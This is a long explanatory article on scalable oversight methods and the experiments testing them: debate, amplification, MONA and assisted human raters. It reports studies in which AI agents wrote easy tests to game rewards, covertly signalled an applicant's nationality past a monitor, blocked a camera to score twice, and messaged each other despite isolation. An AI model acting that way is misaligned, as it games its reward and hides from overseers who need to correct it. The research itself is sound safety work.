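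Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true but says they can't all be true. Whichever claim Alice chooses is probably true, so Bob's figure is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again among ten smaller claims, his error shrinks to about 0.01. So Alice gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't locate. This resembles the condition for sound incentives in informed oversight, where the overseer may be wrong as long as the agent can't predict in which direction.

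Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find probabilities good enough for this without using too much more computation than Alice. The bound on his computation grows about eightfold with each extra claim Alice makes at a step, so each step can contain only a few claims.

The protocol can also reject honest arguments. If Alice's conclusion depends on ten claims all being true, Bob can assign each a 90% chance of being true and treat the conclusion as doubtful. The theorem therefore requires an honest Alice to have a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The ten-claim argument has ρ = 10. If the conclusion is that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have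 to be wrong before they stopped being a majority.

The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels. With five levels, that is about 1/4,000 for ρ = 4 and 1/1,000,000 for ρ = 10, so a chain of claims that must all be true gives a very weak training signal. If Alice has only an unstable argument, she loses even when it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish a correct unstable argument from a false one. The first version of their theorem defined stability incorrectly, which they fixed in a July 2026 revision.

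### How well judges do

Experiments with real judges have given mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews them and adds new results. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer reading questions. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate did help when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the judge could see everything, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of debate's benefit therefore probably comes from showing the judge evidence. That would help Hugh when Arthur has read something Hugh hasn't, but less when Hugh has the whole contract and can't understand it.

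Carro and colleagues asked 507 people about little-known developments in science and technology. They arranged for about half to begin with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among people who questioned a single model assigned to defend one answer, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

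This is an improvement, but random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. With roughly 100 people in each condition, chance could explain the nine-point gap between the two final scores. The stronger evidence is that people changed their minds towards the truth more often than away from it.

Pooling several people's judgements worked better. When the researchers combined separate votes and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Discussion among the judges didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% after. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, though they made up only 28% of the sample. Hugh could use judges' confidence to decide which cases need a closer look.

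AI judges benefited less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models could already answer many of the questions, so some had little room to improve, but the falls show that a debate can also lead a judge to abandon a correct answer.

Carro and colleagues also had copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss the debates in panels of three, after giving some of them true beliefs about the topic and others false ones. Copies in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for copies in the majority. Copies with the right answer changed it more often than copies with the wrong one, though the difference could be due to chance. When the researchers required the panel to agree, its accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of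 seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Copies of one model may therefore need to vote separately or be joined by judges from other models.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters who follow the rules and say nothing false can still cause harm by disclosing information that the overseer wants kept private, because everything they write goes into the transcript. For instance, debaters arguing about the storage contract might quote patient records that the judge has no right to see.

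### Asking the same model again

Developers can save a model's state and restore it later, so an overseer can question a copy that doesn't know what has happened since. Barnes's team used this to stop debaters from changing the meaning of their words. In one of their physics questions, about an iceberg with an air bubble inside it, a dishonest debater could use "the iceberg" to mean only the ice in one part of the argument and both the ice and the bubble in another. A judge who saw only one part at a time would not notice.

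Under their rule, the opponent can ask a copy of the debater, saved just after it wrote the word, whether it meant the word to include the bubble. This copy has no information about which answer will be useful later. If its answers vary, asking several times will expose a contradiction. If it always gives the same answer, the opponent can attack whichever claim fails under that meaning. The method forces the debater to be consistent, but an honest opponent still has to show that the consistent story is false.

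Guan and colleagues designed a protocol that doesn't need an honest opponent. A powerful model, the prover, gives a result for a large computation, and a much weaker verifier checks it. During the computation, the prover consults an oracle, which is any source of answers that the verifier can also consult but can't look inside, such as an expert's judgement or a large database. In one of their examples, a model reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken. An expert could check the report by reading all the records, but that would be far too expensive for a single training example.

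The prover prepares a long coded record of the computation, including every answer it claims the oracle gave, and keeps the record to itself. The verifier asks for one entry, restores the prover to the moment it completed the record, and asks for another. The verifier uses some entries to check that the computation followed the agreed steps. For others, it asks the oracle the same question and compares the answers.

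Without the restoring, a dishonest prover could make up each entry to fit the ones it had already given. After each restoration it has no memory of the other questions, so its reply can depend only on the current one, as if it had written down a complete record in advance. Other proof systems instead use cryptography to make the prover commit to its record before it receives the questions. In a test on a standard computation, Guan and colleagues' prover ran about twice as fast as the prover in one of the best of these systems.

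The verifier can get by with a few questions only if the computation is robust. Guan and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same even when a share ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A prover that wants to defend a false result must then falsify more than that share of them. If the verifier checks *t* answers at random, the chance that it misses every false one is at most

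(1 − ε)^*t*.

With ε = 0.3, 13 checks bring this below 1%, while ε = 0.01 requires 459. The number of checks needed grows in proportion to 1/ε and doesn't depend on the size of the computation.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with a version of the 2018 digit experiment. Their oracle was a program that sees six pixels of an image and decides whether they suggest a given digit. It identified the right digit only 59.4% of the time. The computation queried the oracle on many random sets of six pixels from the same image, up to 2^26 times (about 67 million), and took the majority answer. Across all sizes, the verifier needed a median of about 76 queries, with a less than one in a trillion chance of accepting a false result. So few queries were enough because the typical ε was about 0.3.

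The test shows that the protocol runs as the theory predicts, but it used an unusually easy case. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images for which the computation was robust. They point out that for a simple majority, the verifier could have sampled about 76 sets of pixels and estimated the result without a prover. The protocol is useful only when the computation does something more complicated with the answers. For the largest computations, the prover took about 60 times as long as running the computation directly, although this overhead would shrink if each oracle query were as slow as consulting a person.

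Many questions that Hugh cares about are not robust. Suppose the computation asks an expert about each of the contract's 600 pages and reports a danger if any page contains one. A single false answer about page 412 reverses the result, so ε has to be less than 1/600, and the verifier may need to check every page. Prover-estimator debate has a similar limitation, since it rejects arguments that one false claim can overturn. Both methods work best when a conclusion rests on many pieces of evidence, none of which is decisive. Guan and colleagues also assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but people often don't.

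### Keeping the copies apart

Separate questioning requires that copies not communicate, although communication helps them when they consult one another. If the restored prover could find out what the verifier had already asked, it could make its new answer fit the earlier ones, and the verifier would see a consistent record of a computation that never took place. An overseer who uses both methods therefore has to let copies share information while they work on a problem, but prevent them from sharing it while they are questioned about the result.

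Guan and colleagues warn that their guarantee fails if a cheating model can write to storage that the verifier doesn't rewind, such as a file, a database or an online account, and read it after the model's own memory is restored. The saved state must also include the source of any random numbers the model uses.

Copies are hard to keep separate in practice. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages during an OpenAI evaluation in July. An agent that edits files and sends messages for its job needs many of the channels that an overseer would have to close or rewind to keep copies separate. It is therefore easier to question copies separately when a model only answers questions than when it works as an agent on a company's systems.

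## Training the agent on the assisted overseer's approval

Hugh's copies spent up to seven hours on one contract, which is too long for most of an agent's decisions. Christiano's plan, which he called bootstrapping, was to train a fast agent on the slow ratings, then have that agent help Hugh with the next set.

In this scheme, Hugh may consult his agent, Arthur, while deciding how to rate one of Arthur's proposals. What the consulted Arthur tells Hugh is also an action, so Hugh's approval governs that choice too. Hugh can consult Arthur about this second rating as well, and so on without end.

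An untrained Arthur is no help, so Hugh at first rates a random sample of actions alone. As Arthur learns to predict these ratings, he becomes a better assistant, which makes Hugh a better judge. The scheme depends on Hugh always being able, with enough time and help, to judge an agent slightly more capable than the one helping him.

### Amplify, distil, repeat

Written as an algorithm, the loop has five steps.

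1. Start with an untrained model, M₀.
2. Amplify. Hugh answers questions or rates actions with the help of several copies of the current model, Mₙ. This combination is Amp(Mₙ).
3. Collect many of the resulting answers or ratings.
4. Distil. Train a new model, Mₙ₊₁, to give those answers, or to earn high ratings, quickly and without help.
5. Return to step 2 with Mₙ₊₁ as the assistant.

Christiano first set this out as an explicit algorithm, called ALBA, in 2016. In ALBA, a person oversees the training of a weak agent, an amplified version of that agent oversees a slightly stronger one, and the process repeats. Researchers now usually call the method iterated amplification, or iterated distillation and amplification (IDA).

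Distillation reduces the human time needed. The ten-level tree that cousin_it described needs 1.1 billion person-days for each answer. Suppose instead that Hugh spends a day on each question and can ask the current model ten smaller questions. M₁ learns to answer as Hugh would alone, M₂ as he would with ten people to consult, and M₃ as he would with ten people who could each consult ten more. If every model copied its target perfectly, M₁₀ would answer as the whole tree would. Each of its training examples would still take only one day of Hugh's time and ten quick answers from M₉.

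### Imitating Hugh or maximising his approval

The new model can learn from the assisted Hugh by imitating his answers, or by giving whatever answers he would rate highest.

Hubinger (2020) analyses the first method, which he calls imitative amplification, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. With unlimited data, model capacity and training time, it would produce HCH, the ideal tree of people consulting one another. Hubinger argues that because the tree consists entirely of humans, developers have some hope of making the result safe if they can control what those humans do.

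An agent that perfectly maximised approval would instead produce what is sometimes called max-HCH. Each answer in the tree would be the one that Hugh, with the same kind of help, would rate highest, even if he would never have written it himself.

Imitating Hugh is safer than maximising his approval when some answers could fool him. Suppose a model can choose among a million answers to the question "Should the clinics sign this contract?" The assisted Hugh would give the best honest answer a score of 0.95, but he would give 1 to another answer that is wrong but very persuasive. A model that maximises his approval gives the wrong answer whenever it finds it, while an imitator gives it only as often as Hugh would write it himself, which is practically never.

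Imitation works poorly when the assisted Hugh becomes more capable than the model that has to copy him, which Christiano considered a big problem. If Hugh settles a question with a forty-step argument and the model can manage only ten steps, its copy may look very similar but contain enough mistakes to be worthless. With approval as the reward, the model could instead give a simpler argument that is sound but limited, and Hugh might rate it 0.7. One suggested fix for imitation is to have Hugh simplify his answers until the model can learn them, as a teacher does for a child.

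Approval may also make training more efficient, because people can usually judge an answer more easily than write one. Developers could use imitation where it works and approval elsewhere. But imitation is likely to fail on the hardest questions, where Hugh is also most likely to approve a wrong answer.

### The 2018 experiments

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the imitative version on five kinds of mathematical puzzle. The model learned to solve the puzzles without an answer key, using only a helper that knew how to split each puzzle into easier ones.

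A short program played Hugh's role in the experiments, and no human took part. In one puzzle, a rule rearranges 64 items, and the question is where item 5 ends up after 13 rearrangements. The program queries the model for item 5's position after six rearrangements. If the model outputs position 40, the program queries it for where an item at position 40 would be after six more. If the model then outputs 22, the program looks up where the rule sends an item at position 22 and gives that as its answer.

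At first the model answers randomly, so its replies are useless. But the program can find the result of two rearrangements with two lookups, and the model learns to copy easy answers like these. The program can then use the model's answers to solve slightly harder questions. To save the program's time, as developers would want to save Hugh's, a second model learns to imitate how the program splits questions, and this imitator produces most of the training examples.

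| Puzzle | What the model had to find | Times the program was consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated rearrangement | Where an item ends up after up to 63 rearrangements | 7,000 |
| Chain of definitions | The value of one variable among 64 that depend on one another | 6,000 |
| Connected groups | The label of the group that contains a given point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of 64 | 24,000 |
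| Pattern search | The sum of all the values that match a pattern | 10,000 |

The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. The directly trained model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while the program had to split at most 24,000 questions (see table). This is encouraging because it suggests that a model needs far fewer examples to learn how a person divides problems than to learn the solutions.

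The experiments don't show that people can divide useful problems in this way. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this and said they had chosen puzzles with exact answers so that they could check the results. Developers also have to train the model on every kind of smaller question that comes up, which was easy for the puzzles but may not be for contracts. The experiments used only imitation, although Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to use rewards.

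They also pointed out that the trained model need not solve a puzzle by the steps that produced its training examples. It may find a shortcut that treats the puzzle as a whole. This makes the model faster but brings back the problem of informed oversight, because Hugh may understand every step he contributed to the training and still not know how the model reaches its answers.

### Rewarding a step before seeing its results

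When a task takes many steps, developers who train on approval also have to decide which rewards should influence each step. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an early action more likely if it leads to high rewards later. An agent can therefore learn to take a first action that makes it easier to fool the overseer in a later evaluation, even if the overseer would never have recommended that action.

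*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method from Google DeepMind that removes this incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The training is myopic, or short-sighted, because each action earns only its own reward. The overseer supplies the foresight by estimating how useful the action will be for the rest of the task.

At step *i*, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that leads to the highest total

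*r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *r*_T,

where *T* is the last step. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

*r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ,

where *A*ᵢ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help. The forecast must not depend on what actually happens after the action. This is close to Christiano's original design, in which Arthur takes the action that Hugh would approve of in advance.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model graded whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered enough cases. One of the programming problems was to decide whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. An agent could submit ten triangles that all do as its tests, then write a program that always answers "True".

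The grade for the tests counted for a tenth as much as the grade for the program. If an honest attempt at the program would pass seven of ten varied tests, the agent's total is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. If the agent writes ten easy tests and passes them all, its total is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so ordinary training strengthens the habit of writing easy tests. Under MONA, the agent gets 0.1 for writing the tests in either case, so it gains nothing by making them easy.

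The results matched this reasoning. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write easy tests. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The agent trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better programs. Both agents received the same grades from the same graders, so the improvement didn't depend on anyone noticing the easy tests.

In the second test, an agent first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text whether to approve the loan. Farquhar and colleagues made up the data so that nationality always indicated the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

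The ordinary agent learned to signal an applicant's nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only the word "Welsh" to "English", it stressed how little money she had left after expenses. The MONA agent did about as well as an agent can without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

The monitor probably didn't cause the ordinary agent's secrecy. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still passed the nationality on covertly. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training. The test shows that later rewards can teach an agent a hidden code, but it is weaker evidence that a monitor's penalties cause the agent to use one.

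The third test was a simple game in which an agent scores a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects the box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with one of the two boxes can push both in and score twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera. The MONA agent didn't, but it completed its task less reliably when the researchers added errors to the overseer's forecasts.

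### What MONA costs, and what it leaves to the overseer

An agent trained with MONA has no incentive to learn a good strategy that its overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first took the move for a mistake, so an overseer who rated it in advance would have discouraged it. Christiano saw the same drawback in refusing every action the overseer doesn't understand.

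MONA can still produce an agent that does better than its overseer, and in that sense it improves on imitation. Suppose the overseer rates each action by how well she expects to do if she takes over afterwards, and her forecasts are correct. If the agent picks the action with the highest forecast, it does at least as well as she would, because the action she would have taken is always one of its options. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this holds over the whole task, as measured by the reward.

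The benefit depends on where the forecasts come from. In one version of the loan test, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish each task and used its result as the approval. The agent learned to signal the nationality to that copy and began cheating again. An overseer could consult a prediction market, but traders might notice the hidden signal and predict a high score without saying why. The safest forecasts come from an overseer who can see why an action would help.

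MONA also doesn't stop an agent from cheating within a single step. In the programming test, the agent could have written a program that listed the expected answer to each test. Copying a painting is also a single action, and Christiano's overseer could still miss it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend combining MONA with better oversight and choosing steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. Critics, copies and insight into the agent's reasoning could all help the overseer judge steps, which would let developers allow larger ones.

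MONA also does not prevent bad behaviour that training never rewarded. Daniel Filan made this distinction when he interviewed David Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA, for the podcast AXRP (2025). MONA removes one reason for an agent to learn harmful plans, but a model might start out with harmful aims, behave well throughout training, and still pursue those aims afterwards.

Farquhar and colleagues saw MONA as preparation for agents whose cheating people would miss. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most cheating.

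### How large a gap an overseer can manage

Bootstrapping assumes that each overseer can judge an agent slightly more capable than the overseer's assistant. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how large that difference can be. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to prevent this.

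The measurements use Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is *G* and the agent's is *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has an even chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They then estimated how a model's skill at overseeing or evading oversight rises with its general ability.

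| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success against an agent 400 points more able |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one player who is secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains a hidden malicious function | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played crisis | 9.4% |

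Debate looks far better than the other games partly because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. In Debate and the wargames, more capable models were better overseers but hardly better at defeating oversight. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from extra ability than overseers did. The stronger attackers did better because they wrote more working backdoors, but these were no harder to spot.

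The estimates in the table already allow for dividing the gap into several steps, as bootstrapping does. An overseer checks a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the overseer of the next. Every check has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Whether extra steps help depends on whether the overseer or the model being checked has the advantage when both are equally able.

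For example, suppose an overseer has an 800-point advantage over an equally able agent in a game, and each point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating in the game. The agent is 1,000 points more able than the first overseer. With a single check, the agent leads by 200 points and the overseer succeeds 24% of the time. With two steps of 500 points, each overseer leads by 300 and wins 85% of the time, so both checks succeed 72% of the time. Six steps give the best possible result, about 86%. With 20 steps the figure falls to 77%, because there are more chances to fail.

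If the agent has the advantage when it and the overseer are equally able, each overseer is more likely to lose than to win, however small the step, and adding checks makes overall success less likely. Engels and colleagues found that one large step is best in these cases, though it is unlikely to succeed. Developers would do better to change the task so that it favours the overseer, for example by making the agent submit small pieces of code that are easy to test.

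These numbers are too uncertain to determine what gap would be safe in a real project. The games are simple, and the models tried to defeat oversight only because the researchers told them to. The estimates also depend on the checks being independent, but an overseer trained by its predecessor may have the same blind spots. Still, the estimated success rate is near 10%, and even a rate several times higher would be far too low for a system that could do serious damage.

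### Trusting the previous round

All of this assumes that a model that passes one check can be trusted to assist with the next. If M₅ has undetected harmful aims, it can mislead Hugh about M₆, and the ratings that train M₆ will be wrong in ways that serve those aims.

Hubinger considered adding an inspection to imitative amplification each time the target of imitation changes. Hugh, helped by the previous model, would use tools to read the new model's internal workings and would try to provoke it into bad behaviour. The overseer would then be at least as strong as any target the new model had learned to imitate.

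That doesn't make the overseer as strong as the new model. To be useful, the model has to find more efficient ways of producing its answers, and it may become more capable than its targets in doing so. Deception may also be easier to hide than to detect, even when the model hiding it is weaker than the overseer. Hubinger concluded that the inspections would probably have to catch deception as soon as it started, before the model began to conceal it. He suggested it might be easier to check whether the model is myopic, meaning that it chooses its answers by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH's answer, rather than by their consequences. MONA makes the training myopic, but someone would still have to check whether the trained model is myopic too.

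Honest mistakes can also accumulate from round to round, as they do in a tree of copies. In the rearrangement puzzle from 2018, each harder question depends on two easier ones. Suppose the model reproduces its target's answer correctly 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. It is right 99% of the time on two or three rearrangements. On four to seven, it needs two correct replies and must reproduce the result correctly, so its accuracy is 0.99³, or 97%. After three more levels, on 32 or more rearrangements, its accuracy is 0.99³¹, or 73%.

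Christiano and colleagues found slightly lower accuracy at each level, but enough training kept the drop small. They could measure this drop because the puzzles had exact answers. With contracts, the only evidence of a mistake may be the judgement of an overseer who relies on the same model, so Hugh would again need to check some answers by a different method.

Mistakes about aims are more dangerous than wrong answers, because a model with the wrong aims may work to keep them. If each round had a 1% chance of producing such a model without anyone noticing, the chance of at least one in 50 rounds would be about 39%. Using fewer rounds would give this fewer chances to happen but widen the gap between one model and the next. Christiano has said that the method is meant to avoid intentionally catastrophic actions, not every catastrophic mistake. Even this more modest goal requires every model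 in the chain to have acceptable intentions.

### Keeping approval without the loop

Some researchers reject iterated amplification but still like the idea of approval-directed agents. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, doubts that any of Christiano's algorithms would work very well. He expects the systems they produce to be too weak to matter much, partly because he thinks a model can't learn through imitation how to keep learning.

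Byrnes's explanation of why approval is appealing comes from Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. An agent that seeks a high rating from Hugh in the future has a reason to deceive or brainwash him. If the agent instead rates its plans by what Hugh would think of them now, a plan to brainwash him gets a low rating, because he dislikes the idea. Demski also warned that the agent's learned model of Hugh may mispredict what he would approve, and may lack the knowledge needed to evaluate an advanced technical plan.

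Iterated amplification is meant to solve both difficulties by training the substitute on real judgements and improving those judgements each round. Byrnes looks for a solution in human psychology instead. He describes a man who is proud of being honest because someone he admires values honesty. The man could deceive that person into thinking well of him, but the thought of doing so feels shameful, so he usually doesn't. Byrnes thinks this shows that an intelligent mind can use imagined approval to judge its own plans. He doesn't claim to know how to build an AI that works this way.

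One commenter on the post was not convinced that iterated amplification is limited to weak systems, and pointed out that GPT-5.4 Pro had probably solved an open problem in mathematics. This is only indirect evidence, because developers can train models on mathematics by having a program check their answers, and the success may have little to do with imitating people. The commenter also suggested rewarding an AI for explanations that its simulated human can understand. This would address the lack of technical knowledge, but it could also reward explanations that merely seem clear.

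Another commenter asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is good. In Christiano's loop, reviews by the real Hugh can correct such drift, but an agent guided only by an imagined Hugh would not have those reviews.

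## Whether assisted overseers judge better, and how they can be misled

The real Hugh's reviews can correct an agent only if his ratings are good, and the plans for extending him depend on AI help improving those ratings. Researchers have tested whether such help works by giving it to people answering questions whose answers the researchers already knew.

### Sharing the rating between people and an AI

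In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had people judge the accuracy of 1,918 individual sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The researchers took the judgements of especially good raters as the correct answers.

They also trained an AI fact-checker. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict as its rating. Its confidence was the share of runs that reached this verdict, so 31 of 50 runs would give a confidence of 0.62.

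The AI rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly. The 475 people, recruited online, were right 75.1% of the time individually, and a majority vote among the five or six who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the researchers used the AI's rating if its confidence was above 0.62 and the people's vote otherwise. This rule left 280 sentences to the people, who rated 71.3% of them correctly, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

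That is a gain of about 30 sentences out of 1,918. The researchers picked 0.62 because it was among the thresholds that worked best on these same sentences, which slightly inflates the result. However, a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone. The rule worked because the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy and the sentences that were hard for the AI were not equally hard for people.

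### What to show the rater

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences where its confidence was low. They divided new ratings among ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different part of the AI's work.

Most kinds of help made no significant difference overall. People who saw the AI's quotations, reasoning and verdict correctly judged 86% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help. But they did significantly worse than people without help on sentences the AI had misjudged, a pattern called over-reliance. Showing only the verdict and confidence score also caused over-reliance, even though the researchers had warned people that the AI could be wrong.

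The best results came from showing only search results and quotations. People who saw these were right 79.3% of the time when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, about the same as people without help (61.5%). Quotations leave the judgement to the rater and can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. When the researchers took a majority vote of these assisted ratings on each of the 280 sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

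Some of that last improvement may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, people without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer gave a significant advantage, and seeing everything, including the verdict and confidence score, made people less accurate than they were without help. Hugh would therefore have to keep testing his assistant as he gained experience, since help that was useful at first might later harm his judgement.

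### Non-experts between a model and an expert

Sandwiching, a general design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, tests oversight methods on a model that is better at a task than some people but worse than experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes how a non-expert who could not do or check the task alone supervises the model with the method under test, while an expert stays out of the process and evaluates the result. If Hugh and a model reviewed the storage contract together, for example, a lawyer could check afterwards whether they had understood the clause on page 412.

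In an early trial, Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people answered exam questions and timed questions about long texts while chatting with an unreliable language model. They did substantially better than either the model alone or people without it. Anthropic called this encouraging because chatting was the simplest form of help it could have tested.

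A later analysis of the same data was less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly. Many participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

A rater can score well without evaluating anything the model wrote, by answering the questions she knows and copying the model's answers to the rest. Suppose she knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and would score 55% alone by guessing the others. The model is right 60% of the time, whether or not she knows the answer. With this strategy she scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 76%, which is 16 points higher than the model. This advantage disappears once the model knows everything she knows.

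Recchia and colleagues ran a trial on subjects that few people know. They asked each of 192 people four questions with two possible answers, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5 answered three of each person's four questions correctly, and the researchers told people that it was usually but not always right. People scored 55% before consulting it and 71% afterwards, compared with the 75% they would have scored by copying all its answers.

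In the 192 cases where the model's own answer was wrong, people got 72 right. In 20 of these, the model had given the correct answer when asked. In another 40, people had noticed contradictions in the model's replies or had used its replies to work out the answer. Some people can therefore oversee a model this way, but in this trial they didn't do it often enough to make up for the correct answers they rejected.

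Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people researched answers from a newer model, GPT-4, online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, which suggests that more time doesn't help an overseer much if she spends it looking for reasons to agree.

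### Harder questions and hidden defects

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) repeated the routing experiment with harder material in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using questions on subjects including science, long documents and deception. They compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini. The model was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time. Accuracy was 69.3% when people handled the cases where the model was unsure, a gain over the model alone that could easily be chance.

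People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for dividing the questions between them would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The model's confidence was a poor guide to where people could help, and on the questions about deception it was no guide at all. This is a serious problem for an overseer who wants to know when to step in.

On the questions where the model was least confident, Xu and colleagues also showed people its two most likely answers, with an explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 percentage points when the model's preferred answer was right, but by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, when it was wrong. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

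The researchers also tried dividing questions into smaller ones, as copies do in HCH. The model split each question into about nine parts and passed those it was unsure of to people. This seemed to help with long texts, where accuracy rose by 25 points, but not with deception. When a conversation was about gardening, the model produced smaller questions about gardening, and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. There were few questions of each type, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the failure is easy to understand. Hugh's copies could make the same mistake if they divided a contract by subject and nobody asked whether the other company was honest.

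People still noticed some things the model missed. They were better at recognising social manipulation and the patterns of everyday fraud, while the model was better at technical threats. The participants were not experts, and experts might have added more.

People who oversee agents can also be confident and wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked with a programming agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced code with a silent defect. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

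*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects findings about the shortcuts behind such mistakes. People take fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. Experienced developers assume that an agent will follow its plan, and that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save a lot of time and usually work. But an agent trained on the resulting approval can get a high rating by writing fluently and passing the tests, whether or not the work is good.

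### Approval based on a false belief

An agent can learn to mislead its rater without any plan to deceive. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rated how well it grasped a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but looked as if it was holding it. People approved, which rewarded the wrong behaviour.

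Lang and Forré propose correcting for what the rater believed. Suppose a rater values several features of an agent's behaviour. If *R*ᵢ is how much she values feature *i*, and λᵢ is how much of it the behaviour really has, the behaviour is worth

λ₁*R*₁ + λ₂*R*₂ + …

Her rating, however, depends on how much of each feature she believes is there. If εᵢ stands for that belief, she gives

ε₁*R*₁ + ε₂*R*₂ + …

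In the robot example, the overseer believes the hand is holding the ball (ε = 1) and gives a rating of 1, so grasping must be worth 1 to her. The hand isn't holding the ball (λ = 0), so what the robot did is worth 0. A developer who knew her belief could reward actual grasping from then on.

The method can fail if the overseer's beliefs never separate two features. For example, if she always thinks a tidy program is also correct, developers can't tell from her ratings which of the two she values. Developers also have to know what the agent did, and in the hardest cases of informed oversight they don't. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to help represent people's beliefs, but their work is theoretical and they have not tested this.

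### Searching for a persuasive proposal

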